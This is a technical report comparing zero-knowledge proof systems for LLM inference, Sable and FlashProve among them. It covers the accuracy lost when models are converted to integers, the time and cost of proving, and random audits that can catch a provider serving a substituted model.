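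Solberg looked for such failures in 3.45 million tokens of real text, made up of an encyclopedia test set, all the prompts from a set of maths word problems, and 2,000 multiple-choice exam prompts. Another 160 sequences of 4,096 tokens contained unusual input, such as one repeated token, random bytes, or phrases typical of attempts to hijack a model. None of these inputs took any of the three models outside the permitted range.

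This is encouraging but limited evidence. The scan covered prompts but not the text the models would generate after them. The real text amounts to about 3,460 separate prompts, so a failure rate of 1 in 1,150 prompts could still have gone unnoticed. The maths prompts all begin with the same eight worked examples, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

In an earlier version, seven rare tokens in Qwen3-32B and two in Qwen3-30B-A3B went out of range when they came first in a prompt, because their rows were unusually small. Solberg added rules for very small rows, and every token in the vocabulary then worked in first position.

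Someone who has the weights could search for a prompt that makes the function fail. If the model is open-weight, the client can run the function and confirm that the server was right to abort. A client of a closed model can't check this, so the provider could refuse to answer and falsely blame an undefined value.

### FlashProve's integer version of Llama 4 Maverick

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Like Sable, it proves an integer function that uses tables in place of the exponential and other awkward steps. The function comes from Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture of experts with about 400 billion weights, of which each token uses about 16 billion.

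FlashProve uses a larger field than Sable, with a prime close to 2^64, so sums that fill much of Sable's range take up only a tiny part of FlashProve's. This makes wrapping much easier to avoid, but each number takes twice as many bits. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and Infobae reports that it only works with mixture-of-experts models.

The most unusual part of FlashProve is its formal verification in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer checks step by step. The team used Lean to prove the protocol's completeness, which means that an honest prover's proof passes, as well as its soundness and zero knowledge. FlashProve has a verifier written in Lean and a much faster one written in C++ for everyday use. According to Help Net Security, the Lean proofs establish that the Lean verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem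 covers.

The C++ verifier has no such guarantee. It agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof, but tests can miss a rare input that only one verifier accepts. An auditor who doubts a particular result could run the slow Lean verifier on the same proof.

Anthropic also warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code are three versions of the system that may not match. A computer can check that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that those definitions describe the intended system. A person has to compare the Lean statements with the paper, and the team supplies a visual tool to help.

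No part of the prover has been formally verified. This matters little for soundness, since a bug in the prover can't make a correct verifier accept a false statement. But secrecy depends on the prover masking the weights properly. If a bug weakened the masking, proofs could leak information about the weights and still pass every check.

None of the Lean theorems covers how closely the integer function matches Meta's original, so they would all hold even if the conversion had ruined the model.

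### How much of a reply each system checks

A transformer's scores at one position depend only on the tokens up to that position. A prover can therefore check a finished reply by running the model once over the prompt and reply, instead of repeating the generation token by token. With a 4-token prompt and a 3-token reply, the prover needs the scores at positions 4, 5 and 6. The reply's last token is never an input, so the run needs only 6 positions.

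Sable uses this to prove every token of the reply and the stopping rule in a single proof. FlashProve offers two acceptance policies, which check less:

| | Sable | FlashProve, default | FlashProve, optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens checked | The whole reply | One token after the input | Every token of a stored reply |
| Required choice | Greedy, or sampling with the client's seed | Greedy | A token within set limits |
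| Rejects a reply cut short | Yes | No | No |
| Longest sequence | 16,384 tokens in tests | 1,024 tokens | 1,024 tokens |

Under the default policy, everything before the checked token counts as input, and the proof doesn't show where the input came from. A provider could write most of a reply with another model and use FlashProve to prove only the next token. To cover a 200-token reply, the provider would need 200 proofs, one for each token.

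The optional policy covers the whole reply in one proof, and Ticong reports that the team measured no difference in speed. The policy accepts tokens that were not the model's top choice, as long as they stay within configured limits. The proof then shows that the text is plausible under the committed model, but not that the model generated it. If the limit allowed any of the model's five highest-scoring tokens, many replies from a smaller model trained on similar data could pass, because the smaller model would often choose one of those five.

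Tighter limits would reject more of these replies but also more honest ones. Random sampling often picks a token that isn't the model's top choice, and scores alone can't show whether chance or another model produced it. Sable avoids this problem because the client's nonce fixes the random draw, so it checks sampled replies as strictly as greedy ones.

### Serving the integer model or proving a stand-in

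Solberg's condition for closing the gap is that the server must run the function that the proof covers. If it runs a different function, the proof does not apply to the served model, however strong the cryptography.

A provider with floating-point servers could try to work around this by sending the integer model's reply whenever a client asks for a proof, but that would leave open the gap that the audit was meant to close. Those clients would get exactly the text that the proof covers. However, an evaluator would ask for proofs throughout its tests and most users would never ask, so the evaluator would test the integer model while most users got the floating-point one.

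If the provider serves the integer model to everyone, an auditor can use a failed check as evidence, because rounding differences can no longer explain a mismatch. An honest provider can produce a proof for any past reply, provided it kept the nonce and the other settings and no value went out of range.

This also makes random audits useful. Suppose users keep their replies and an auditor demands proofs for a random 1%, which the provider can't predict. A provider that had substituted a different model in 300 replies would have about a 95% chance of being caught, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. With 10 substitutions, the chance would be about 10%. Random audits therefore detect routine cost-cutting well, but a user who worries about one particular reply still needs a proof of that reply.

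A provider could also use FlashProve this way if it served the integer version of Maverick, always chose the top token and kept each conversation within 1,024 tokens. Anthropic has not announced any use of FlashProve in its commercial Claude services, and Ticong notes that the code repository describes the prototype as an unmaintained research artifact.

Sable has a serving engine for its integer function, but its proofs would gradually reveal a closed model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but its integer model is impractical for most commercial services because it has a token limit and its exact check works only with greedy decoding. Song's FlashProve-Next instead claims to leave floating-point serving unchanged. A closed-model provider that wants to serve the model it proves would need one system that covers whole replies, as Sable does, and hides the weights, as FlashProve does.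 It would also have to accept the integer model's lower accuracy.

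## How much capability does the integer model lose?

The integer model loses some quality, and how much depends on a few design decisions. Published tests show losses of up to two points on standard exams when those decisions are good, but bad decisions make the converted model write nonsense.

Every such test compares the integer model with some original on some set of prompts. Yoon and colleagues write their fidelity error, which the first section described in words, as

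δ_d(M, Q; D) = E_{x∼D}[ d(M(x), M_Q(x)) ].

Here M is the original model, M_Q is the integer model that the conversion Q produces, and E is the average over prompts x from the distribution D.

The measured error depends heavily on the choice of d, the measure of how far apart two outputs are. Suppose that at one position the original model gives "cat" a probability of 0.51 and "dog" 0.49, and the integer model reverses the two. If d is 1 whenever the models rank different tokens first, the error at this position is 1, the largest possible. If d is the difference in the probability of "cat", the error is 0.02. If d is KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, the error is about 0.0008.

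Most researchers in this field report greedy agreement, the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first. They also report perplexity, which measures how well a single model predicts human-written text. A perplexity of 5 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely tokens.

### Sable against BF16 and two 8-bit formats

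Solberg compared Sable's integer versions of three open-weight models with the BF16 originals and with versions in two 8-bit formats that providers already deploy. These formats were FP8, which is floating-point, and SmoothQuant INT8, which turns the inputs of matrix products into 8-bit integers. Solberg simulated both formats inside a BF16 program, so their results may differ slightly from those of real 8-bit servers.

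The perplexity and agreement figures come from 296,815 positions in WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. The last two columns give the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level maths word problems.

| Model | Version | Perplexity compared with BF16 | Greedy agreement with BF16 | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
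| Qwen2.5-32B | BF16 | – | – | 83.2 | 88.6 |
| | FP8 | +0.7% | 95.5% | 83.0 | 88.4 |
| | SmoothQuant INT8 | +1.6% | 93.9% | 83.2 | 88.2 |
| | Sable | +8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | BF16 | – | – | 81.8 | 93.9 |
| | FP8 | +0.5% | 94.8% | 81.9 | 94.3 |
| | SmoothQuant INT8 | +1.7% | 92.4% | 81.8 | 94.2 |
| | Sable | +6.6% | 82.4% | 80.4 | 92.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | BF16 | – | – | 79.6 | 92.7 |
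| | FP8 | +0.3% | 95.9% | 79.3 | 92.2 |
| | SmoothQuant INT8 | −0.4% | 95.5% | 79.5 | 92.1 |
| | Sable | +1.9% | 88.7% | 78.0 | 91.4 |

Sable's integer models did worse than both 8-bit formats in every column. On Qwen2.5-32B, the 8.3% rise in perplexity means the integer model gives the true next token about 8% less probability on average. The exam losses are smaller, at 1.4 points on MMLU (about 200 of 14,042 questions) and 0.6 points on GSM8K (about 8 problems).

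The two models differ more by greedy agreement than by accuracy. On Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's first choice differs from the original's at 13.7% of positions. But the original's first choice is the true next word at 62.0% of positions and the integer model's is at 60.4%, a net loss of 1.6 points. At most of the positions where they disagree, either both models are wrong or a correct guess by the integer model offsets one by the original. Ordinary prose often has several reasonable continuations, and a tiny numerical change can alter which one ranks first.

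### Why the exam losses are larger on Qwen3

Both Qwen3 models lose less than Qwen2.5-32B on perplexity, but at least as much on MMLU and more on GSM8K. Solberg traced the MMLU result to each model's confidence in its answers. A model answers an MMLU question by giving one of four letters the highest score, and an error can change the answer more easily when the margin between the best and second-best letters is small. In the BF16 versions, the median margin is 8.3 for Qwen2.5-32B, but only 5.6 for Qwen3-32B and 5.8 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Scores are on a logarithmic scale, so a margin of 5.6 means the model gives the first letter about 270 times the probability of the second.

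The integer conversion shifts this margin by roughly 2 on all three models. That shift can change an answer only when the margin is already small, and the Qwen3 models have more small margins. If this holds more widely, conversion will reduce performance most on questions near the limit of a model's ability. Tests for dangerous capabilities often ask such questions, so an average loss on an easy exam may understate the change on those tests.

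Qwen3-32B loses accuracy on GSM8K for a different reason. It sometimes starts an answer by thinking aloud instead of working straight through the problem. The BF16 version did so in 92 of its 1,319 answers and Sable's version in 527. Sable's version got 89.2% of its thinking-aloud answers right and 94.2% of its direct answers. With the same success rates but the BF16 version's mix of styles, it would have scored about 93.9%, the same as BF16. This calculation assumes that the style doesn't depend on how hard the problem is, which may not be true.

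SmoothQuant INT8 also changed the style often, in 324 answers, but scored slightly higher than BF16. So the change of style is not specific to proofs. It shows that small rounding errors can change how a model begins its reply. Whether a model refuses a request may also depend on how the reply begins, but Solberg did not test refusals.

Average scores also hide changes on individual prompts. On GSM8K, the BF16 version of Qwen3-32B solved 54 problems that Sable's version got wrong, and Sable's version solved 31 that BF16 got wrong. The net loss is 23 problems, but the result changed on 85, or 6% of the test.

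### Which steps lose the accuracy

To find the cause, Solberg made the integer steps of Qwen2.5-32B more precise one at a time, measuring perplexity after each change. Replacing the softmax table with exact floating-point arithmetic made no difference, and neither did a more precise activation function. Storing the queries and keys in 12 bits instead of 8 removed 37% of the gap to BF16 and raised greedy agreement to 88.6%.

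Solberg did not find what causes the other 63%. The most likely sources are the 8-bit inputs to every matrix product and the 8-bit attention values. The model with 12-bit queries and keys isn't provable as it stands, because the larger scores would fall outside the exponential table. Solberg estimates that a provable version would raise proving time by 30% for 4,096 tokens and 68% for 16,384.

A better choice of scales can recover some accuracy without extra proving. The softmax table fixes the scale of each query–key product, but the designer can still choose how finely to store the query and the key. An earlier version of Sable gave all the spare precision to the keys. Choosing the split separately for each group of attention heads cut the perplexity gap by 23% on Qwen3-32B and by 53% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, and raised MMLU scores by 2.6 and 3.0 points, respectively.

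The best place to add precision differs between models. On Qwen3-32B, leaving the input to the layer's last matrix product unrounded removed 57% of the remaining gap, while 12-bit queries and keys removed only 21%. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, 12-bit queries and keys closed the gap completely, and no other single step helped measurably. A developer would therefore have to repeat the search for each new model. Both results rest on only 24 passages of text, and the losses in the table come from one researcher's first design.

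### A model that wrote nonsense

Lim and Yong had a much worse result with their proof system, Sampled Layerwise Proofs (SLP). They converted TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion weights, to integers using a general-purpose tool that chose the scales. The tool used 12 bits for each number in the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The converted model replied in fragments.

The residual stream needs more bits than anything else because it has to hold large values and still register small updates. If its largest value were 1,000, for example, a 12-bit format would have steps of about 0.49, and an update of 0.2 would round to zero. With 24 bits, the steps would be about 0.0001, and the update would be preserved. TinyLlama adds 44 updates to the residual stream, two for each of its 22 layers, and each rounding error passes into all later layers.

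Lim and Yong switched to a tool designed for language models, which keeps the residual stream at about 24 bits and rounds only the inputs to operations that need narrower numbers. They tested both tools on 16 short prompts, with eight generated tokens each. When they gave the integer model the original model's text and had it predict only the next token, the match rate rose from 16% with the first tool to about 90% with the second. Setting every number to 16 bits made the conversion fail, because an intermediate result became too large for the proof system.

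A poor choice of scales can ruin a model even with a 24-bit residual stream. In one run, Lim and Yong ignored the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end when they set the scales, and the match rate fell to 3% because those rare large values carry necessary information. The choice of sample text hardly mattered. Scales chosen from one random sequence gave the same results as scales chosen from Wikipedia text, and Solberg gained nothing by choosing Sable's scales on text similar to the test text.

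Lim and Yong then ran a larger comparison on WikiText-2. The repaired integer model agreed with a 32-bit floating-point version of TinyLlama at 84.8% to 84.9% of 334,705 positions, and its perplexity was about 8.5% higher. Because the reference was 32-bit rather than BF16, these figures are not strictly comparable with Solberg's. They ran this comparison only on TinyLlama. They also proved parts of a run of Llama-2-70B, which has 70 billion weights, but did not measure how closely its integer version follows the original.

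### Activations need more bits than weights

Yoon and colleagues ran the broadest study, on nine models from GPT-2 Small, with about 124 million weights, to Qwen3-30B-A3B. They separately varied the precision of the weights and of the activations, which are the numbers a model computes while it runs, such as the outputs of each matrix product. With 16-bit activations and 8-bit weights, perplexity stayed below about 1.2 times the BF16 level. With 8-bit activations and 16-bit weights, it rose to more than 10 times that level for most models. Most models needed 12 or 14 bits for their activations.

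Weights are easier to convert to integers than activations because the developer knows all the weights in advance and can fit the scale to them exactly. Activations depend on the prompt, and Yoon and colleagues used sample text to fix one scale for each group of activations. If the largest value in the sample is 1,000, the values that 8 bits can store are about 7.9 apart, so an activation of 3 rounds to zero. If that activation is in a row whose largest value is 10, a scale fitted to the row would space the values about 0.079 apart and store the 3 almost exactly.

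When Yoon and colleagues let the scale adapt to each token, perplexity at 12 bits improved in 17 of 18 comparisons. The largest gain was on Llama-3.1-8B, where perplexity on a set of web pages fell from 17.30 to 9.13, compared with 9.12 for BF16. This adaptation helps explain how Sable, whose scales adapt to each row, can use 8-bit inputs and lose only a few percent.

The second weak point is the inverse square root in normalization. Yoon and colleagues replaced it with a table of 65,536 evenly spaced entries. The table's input is the average of the squared activations, which ranged from 0 to about 65,461 at one point in Qwen2.5-7B, so neighbouring entries lay almost 1 apart. About two thirds of the inputs were so small that they rounded to the entry for zero. For example, inputs of 0.04 and 0.36 would get the same output, although their inverse square roots are 5 and about 1.7.

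The effect on whole models was severe. The table below gives perplexity on WikiText-2 as a multiple of the perplexity with exact functions. In both columns, all the other lookup tables have 65,536 entries.

| Model | Normalization table with 2^16 entries | Normalization table with 2^24 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,127 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,497 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 | 1.000 |
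| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 131 | 1.001 |

Enlarging this one table repaired all four models. The same small table had worked well on GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-3B, so a designer who tested only small models would have missed the problem. Sable instead avoids the problem by keeping the leading 15 or 16 bits of the input, which gives small inputs about the same relative precision as large ones.

Yoon and colleagues also found that perplexity can look acceptable while the model's predictions change. They counted how many of the five most likely tokens each integer model shared with the BF16 model. For the five largest models, with 16-bit weights and activations and the larger normalization table where needed, the overlap was 94% to 97%. With 12 bits, it fell to between 61% and 90%. Lim and Yong's TinyLlama, whose matrix inputs have 12 bits, had an overlap of 82.5%.

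These results suggest that an integer model with 16-bit activations could come much closer to its original than Sable's integer models do. But Yoon and colleagues simulated integer arithmetic on floating-point hardware and left parts of the attention calculation in floating point, so a complete integer model would lose more. The simulation also adds rounding errors, so the best figures partly reflect the simulator's errors. In a check on nine matrix products from GPT-2 Small, running the 16-bit version in BF16 added a relative error of about 0.0017, more than twice the 0.0007 from quantization.

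Sable also couldn't adopt 16-bit inputs without a redesign. The product of two 16-bit numbers can reach about 2^30, so the sum of just two such products can exceed Sable's prime. FlashProve's larger field leaves far more room for these sums.

### What greedy agreement means for a check

FlashProve's integer version of Llama 4 Maverick agrees with the 16-bit model more often than Sable's versions agree with theirs. According to Solberg, its first choice of next token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of WikiText-2 passages and 9.4% on another. Anthropic did not run a task benchmark, and these figures don't measure how much worse the integer version is at answering questions.

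The last column of the table gives the probability that 20 tokens in a row would match if positions were independent. For Sable on Qwen2.5-32B, this is 0.863^20, or about 5%.

| Version | Reference | Greedy agreement | 20 tokens match, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, Qwen2.5-32B | BF16 | 95.5% | 40% |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 16-bit model | 93.2% and 90.6% | 24% and 14% |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | BF16 | 88.7% | 9% |
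| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | BF16 | 86.3% | 5% |
| SLP, TinyLlama | 32-bit model | 84.9% | 4% |
| Sable, Qwen3-32B | BF16 | 82.4% | 2% |

Honest replies will therefore usually fail if a provider serves the original model and the auditor checks them against the integer model. The problem doesn't come only from proofs, since the FP8 row shows that a BF16 reply would often fail a strict check against an ordinary 8-bit version of the same model.

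Independence is only a rough assumption because some passages are much easier to predict than others. Both models will finish a common phrase the same way but may differ on the first word of a new sentence. Suppose agreement were 99% in half of all passages and 73.6% in the other half. The average would still be 86.3%, but a 20-token passage would match in full about 41% of the time. The 5% figure could therefore be far too low for short replies. This makes little difference for long replies, because even with 99% agreement throughout, a 500-token reply has less than a 1% chance of matching in full.

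The WikiText-2 figures also come from human-written text, which both models are given at each position regardless of what they would have written themselves. A model's own greedy replies are often more predictable than an encyclopedia article, which would raise agreement. Sampling would lower agreement if the two models used different random numbers, since even two copies of one model would then write different replies.

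Lim and Yong's small test is the only direct evidence here on whole replies. Of 16 eight-token replies from the integer model, 31% matched the floating-point model's reply exactly. If each token matched independently at the WikiText-2 agreement rate, about 27% of replies would match. With only 16 replies, the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 56%, so the test can't show whether the independence assumption holds. When the integer model was fed the floating-point model's text, about 90% of its tokens matched. When it wrote freely, only about half matched those at the same positions in the floating-point model's reply, because after the first mismatch the two models were continuing different text.

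Part of the measured disagreement may come from the reference. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even when they always pick the most likely token. Lim and Yong ran a fixed model repeatedly on the same input and GPU, and 4 of 20 repeat runs produced different tokens from the first run.

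Some audits use a model's probabilities rather than its chosen tokens, so greedy agreement is weak evidence that they will give the same result on the integer model. Yoon and colleagues built a proof for one such audit, which tests whether a text was in the training data by averaging the probabilities of the text's least likely tokens. Their 16-bit integer models identified about 98% of the low-probability positions that the BF16 models did. For Llama-3.1-8B at 12 bits, the figure was between 73% and 76%, so the test could give a different result on the integer model.

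### When the difference becomes a loss of quality

If the developer serves the integer model to everyone, this disagreement doesn't affect the audit, and a comparison with BF16 only measures the loss in quality. On the three models Solberg tested, a customer would get one or two more wrong answers per 100 exam questions.

This holds only if the evaluators ran their dangerous-capability tests on the integer model too. Tests of the original aren't enough, because the integer model can succeed where the original fails, even though it is slightly weaker overall. On GSM8K, Sable's integer version of Qwen3-32B solved 31 problems that the original got wrong. Conversion could also weaken the model's refusals as easily as its abilities.

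Tests of the integer model don't cover every risk either. The developer still has the original weights, which its staff may use and a thief could steal and run in floating point. An evaluator worried about those risks also has to test the original model, because it will usually be more capable.

The right baseline for measuring the loss is the format a provider already serves, which isn't always BF16. Song lists BF16, FP8 and a 4-bit format called MXFP4 as formats that production servers run natively. For a provider that already serves FP8, moving to Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B would raise perplexity by about 7.6%, compared with 8.3% from BF16, and lower scores by 1.2 points on MMLU and 0.4 on GSM8K. The loss is only slightly smaller than from BF16 because the two formats perform so similarly.

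In the published figures, the integer model differs from BF16 at 13.7% of positions and FP8 differs from BF16 at 4.5%. The integer model and FP8 must therefore differ at between 9.2% and 18.2% of positions, so serving FP8 would not make replies pass a strict check against the integer model. Solberg did not measure this rate directly.

### Tests that are still missing

The published tests are short and mostly easy. Solberg's longest accuracy tests used passages of 2,048 tokens and maths answers of up to 1,024, although Sable can prove 16,384 tokens. Yoon and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and short passages. None of the published tests covered long agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

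Small losses could add up over such tasks. If a model completes each step correctly 99% of the time and every step has to succeed, it finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 98.5% per step, it finishes 22% of the time. The effect may be smaller in practice because agents can repair some of their mistakes, but one-question exams can't measure the effect.

The models in these studies are also well behind the current frontier. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024 and Qwen3 from 2025, and Maverick is the only one with hundreds of billions of weights. Frontier models may have wider margins, which would protect them from rounding errors, or larger outliers, which would make them harder to convert. Outsiders don't have a closed model's weights, so its developer would have to run these tests or let an evaluator run them.

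Solberg also prompted the Qwen3 models as plain text predictors, without the conversation format that chat services use. Customers would use the model in that format, usually with a system prompt and random sampling, and no one has published a figure for how much capability the integer version loses under those conditions.

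## How much time and money do the proofs cost?

The integer model's lower accuracy affects every answer, but a provider pays for a proof only when it makes one. For each proved answer, the customer waits for the integer model to write the answer, for the provider to produce the proof, and for their own computer to download and check the proof.

### Serving the integer model

Solberg timed Sable's serving engine against SGLang, a popular open-source serving program, on the same GPU. Both ran Qwen2.5-32B with 4,096-token prompts and 512-token replies.

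| Version | One request: first token | One request: tokens per second | 32 requests: first token | 32 requests: tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer model, Sable's engine | 1.24 s | 27.5 | 38.8 s | 428.5 |
| FP8, SGLang | 0.46 s | 25.3 | 14.6 s | 542.0 |
| BF16, SGLang | 0.72 s | 21.0 | 23.2 s | 269.7 |

With a single request, the integer model generates text about as fast as FP8, because both spend most of each step reading 8-bit weights from memory. With 32 requests, the FP8 server finishes in about 45 seconds and the integer engine in about 77, so each reply takes about 70% more GPU time. Three quarters of that gap comes from processing the prompts. Sable's engine processes them two at a time, while SGLang processes many together with carefully tuned kernels, so better software could probably close some of the gap. BF16 performs poorly with 32 requests because its larger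 weights left memory for only about 19 at once.

Sable's engine runs the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B more slowly than Qwen3-32B, even though Qwen3-30B-A3B should be quick to run because it uses only about a tenth of its weights for each token. It generates 5 tokens per second for one request and 131 for a batch of 32, compared with 26.6 and 412 for Qwen3-32B, which uses all its weights. Solberg explains that the engine computes the experts with a routine from the prover, which suits long sequences but wastes most of the GPU when the model generates one token at a time.

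### Producing the proof

In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang's zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens of a 13-billion-weight model on one A100 GPU. In 2025, zkGPT took about 22 seconds to prove GPT-2 on a 16-core processor. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) say in the peer-reviewed paper *DeepProve* that zkGPT only partly proves a single token and that zkLLM concentrates on particular components, such as softmax. Their system proves every generated token, at about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, or up to 1,855 when several machines share the work.

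The table gives current figures for larger models, as reported by each system's developers. Sable's times are for one RTX PRO 6000 GPU, with checking done on one processor core. FlashProve's are for one H100 GPU and 24 processor threads.

| System and model | Tokens per request | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 19 s |
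| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | 40 s |
| Sable, Qwen3-32B | 4,096 | 121.8 s | 165.1 MiB | 27 s |
| Sable, Qwen3-32B | 16,384 | 668.7 s | 476.7 MiB | 56 s |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | 84.7 s | 106.2 MiB | 20 s |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024 | 223 s for 24 requests | 18.78 MB | 17 s |

FlashProve's speed works out to about 110 tokens per second and 9.3 GPU-seconds per request, including the time spent hiding the weights, which Sable doesn't hide. According to Infobae, Anthropic reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model, which would take FlashProve about 9 seconds.

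The company Attestable also claimed in August 2026 to have a fast prover. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* gives its speed as 53 tokens per second on one H100 for Gemma 4 31B, with a single sequence of about 16,000 tokens. At that speed, a proof would take about five minutes, which is plausible next to Sable's 397.5 seconds for a model of similar size. But Attestable labelled its benchmarks "alpha", and by 12 August it had not said which proof system it used or published anything that would let others repeat the benchmarks, so nobody outside the company could check that the proofs are sound.

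A proof takes much longer than an answer because the prover has to encode and hash the intermediate values that the server discards. For 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's prover commits to about 83 billion of these values and 34 billion weights, and proves about 108 billion table lookups. It also goes through the model twice. The random numbers in the proof depend on the commitments to all the intermediate values, so the prover has to finish the whole computation before it can prove any layer. The values don't fit in memory, so it computes them again, one layer at a time.

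Long conversations take longer to prove per token than short ones once attention accounts for most of the proving time. Attention scores every token against itself and each earlier token, so a sequence of 16,384 tokens has about 134 million pairs per attention head, while four sequences of 4,096 tokens have about 34 million in total. Sable proves those four sequences together in 253 seconds, compared with 397.5 for the single long one. In trial runs, neither a single sequence of 32,768 tokens nor eight sequences of 4,096 fit in the GPU's 96 GB of memory. Long coding sessions often exceed 32,768 tokens.

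Developers also face some one-time setup requirements. Sable's software takes about 24 minutes to compile GPU programs the first time it runs on a machine. Besides the 39-minute commitment step, FlashProve needs 260 to 290 GB of ordinary memory alongside the GPU, depending on the source.

### What the overhead figures are measured against

Proving overhead is the time to prove an answer divided by the time to produce it, so a slower server lowers the overhead. Solberg reports that Sable's proofs of Qwen2.5-32B take 41 to 50 times as long as its own serving engine needs for the same tokens. Compared with FP8 in SGLang, the overhead for a 4,096-token proof is about 90 times. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the overhead is only 17 to 21 times, mainly because Sable's engine generates text slowly. The shortest of those proofs takes 41 times as long as the engine needs just to read the prompt.

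The length of the reply also matters. Solberg's timings use replies of 16 tokens. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of tokens, a 512-token reply would take about 104 seconds to prove. An FP8 server that handles one request at a time would need about 21 seconds to generate that reply, so the overhead would be about 5. A server that handles 32 requests at once uses about 1.4 GPU-seconds per request, which raises the overhead to about 74. The higher figure is more realistic because commercial providers batch their requests.

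Help Net Security puts FlashProve's overhead at about 72 times ordinary serving per GPU across runs and 94 times at the heaviest load. Ticong explains that the comparison is with prompt processing, so it leaves out generating replies, which takes much more GPU time per token. For long replies, the overhead relative to all of serving would therefore be lower than 72 times.

Proving time also depends on how much of a reply each proof covers. Proving a 200-token reply would take about 31 minutes of GPU time under FlashProve's default policy of one token per proof, and about 9 seconds under its looser optional policy.

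Solberg prices the GPU at a public rental rate of $2.50 per hour. At that rate, a 4,096-token proof of Qwen2.5-32B costs 6.4 cents, or 4.4 cents if the prover handles four sequences together, and a 16,384-token proof costs 28 cents. The proofs therefore cost between $11 and $17 per million tokens. Serving the 4,096-token request with FP8 would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

If an H100 also cost $2.50 per hour, FlashProve's proofs would cost about $6 per million tokens. Most of the advantage over Sable's proofs for dense models comes from Maverick using only 16 billion weights per token. Solberg adjusts for this by dividing proving time by the number of tokens and the number of weights each token uses. zkLLM takes 30.2 trillionths of a second per weight per token, FlashProve takes 0.56, and Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 for Qwen2.5-32B. Part of the improvement since zkLLM comes from faster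 GPUs.

Even at these speeds, proving everything is impractical for a large service. A provider handling a billion tokens a day would need about 105 H100s running continuously to prove them all with FlashProve.

### Downloading and checking

A customer who asks for a Sable proof of a 4,096-token request gets a short answer in about two seconds. The proof follows after a minute and a half. On a 100-megabit connection, the proof takes about 11 seconds to download and then 19 seconds to check, so the customer has a verified answer roughly two minutes after asking. With FlashProve, the customer would wait nearly four minutes for a full batch of 24 to finish, then check the proof in 17 seconds.

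Sable's proofs are so large because, at each of the 153 positions that the verifier opens, the prover has to send four neighbouring 4-byte values from every one of about 32,600 columns of data. This comes to 76 MiB, more than half of the 134.8 MiB proof. A provider that attached such a proof to each of a million answers a day would send out about 141 terabytes daily. An auditor can easily handle a few hundred proofs of this size, but an ordinary chat service can't handle one for every answer.

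Sable's verifier spends only 1.3 of its 19 seconds in compiled code and most of the rest in slower Python code. Solberg estimates that a fully compiled verifier would take a few seconds.

Shrinking the proof is harder. The usual method is recursion, in which the prover makes a second, smaller proof that the verifier would accept the first. The second proof has to cover everything the verifier does, including about 4.2 million hash computations for a 4,096-token request. Solberg built and timed the part that proves the hashing, which would add about 5.5 seconds, or 6%, to the proving time. The part that proves the verifier's arithmetic and the layers that would hide the weights do not exist yet.

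### Why fewer bits don't make proofs much cheaper

Giving the integer model fewer bits, as ordinary quantization does, may save little money on proofs. Yoon and colleagues proved three sizes of GPT-2 with DeepProve at precisions between 8 and 16 bits, and the proving time hardly changed. As long as every value fits in the prover's number system, an 8-bit multiplication and a 16-bit one each take a single operation, and the proof needs the same number of lookups.

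Smaller lookup tables didn't speed up proving either. Yoon and colleagues cut the tables for two functions in GPT-2 Small from 2^16 entries to 2^8, and the proving time went from 102.65 seconds to 104.75, a difference within measurement noise. The lookup work fell from 1.3 seconds to 0.5, but it was only about 1% of the total. When they enlarged both tables to 2^24 entries, the proving time rose to 265.54 seconds.

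That last result probably applies more to GPT-2 than to larger models. The work needed for a lookup proof depends on both the size of the table and the number of lookups. GPT-2 Small made about 0.8 million lookups in this test, so the table, with 16.8 million entries, had about 20 times as many entries as there were lookups. Sable's main table has 67 million entries, but a 4,096-token proof uses it about 108 billion times, so the table adds very little to the total work.

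Developers therefore have little reason to accept the accuracy loss of 8-bit activations if they have the resources for 16-bit ones. But the proving work increases sharply when values become too large for the number system, because the prover then has to split each one into several pieces. In Sable's small field, 16-bit inputs would already require this splitting.

### Proving only some requests

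The simplest way to spend less is to prove only a random sample of answers, as in the audits described earlier. If a provider substitutes a cheaper model for a fraction f of its answers, and an auditor demands proofs for n random ones, the auditor catches at least one substitution with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n.

With f = 1% and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The total number of answers doesn't matter, so 300 proofs are enough whether the provider gave 100,000 answers or 100 million. The table shows how the work grows as substitutions become rarer, at FlashProve's 9.3 GPU-seconds per request.

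| Share of answers substituted | Proofs needed for a 95% chance of catching one | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 4.5 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 46 minutes |
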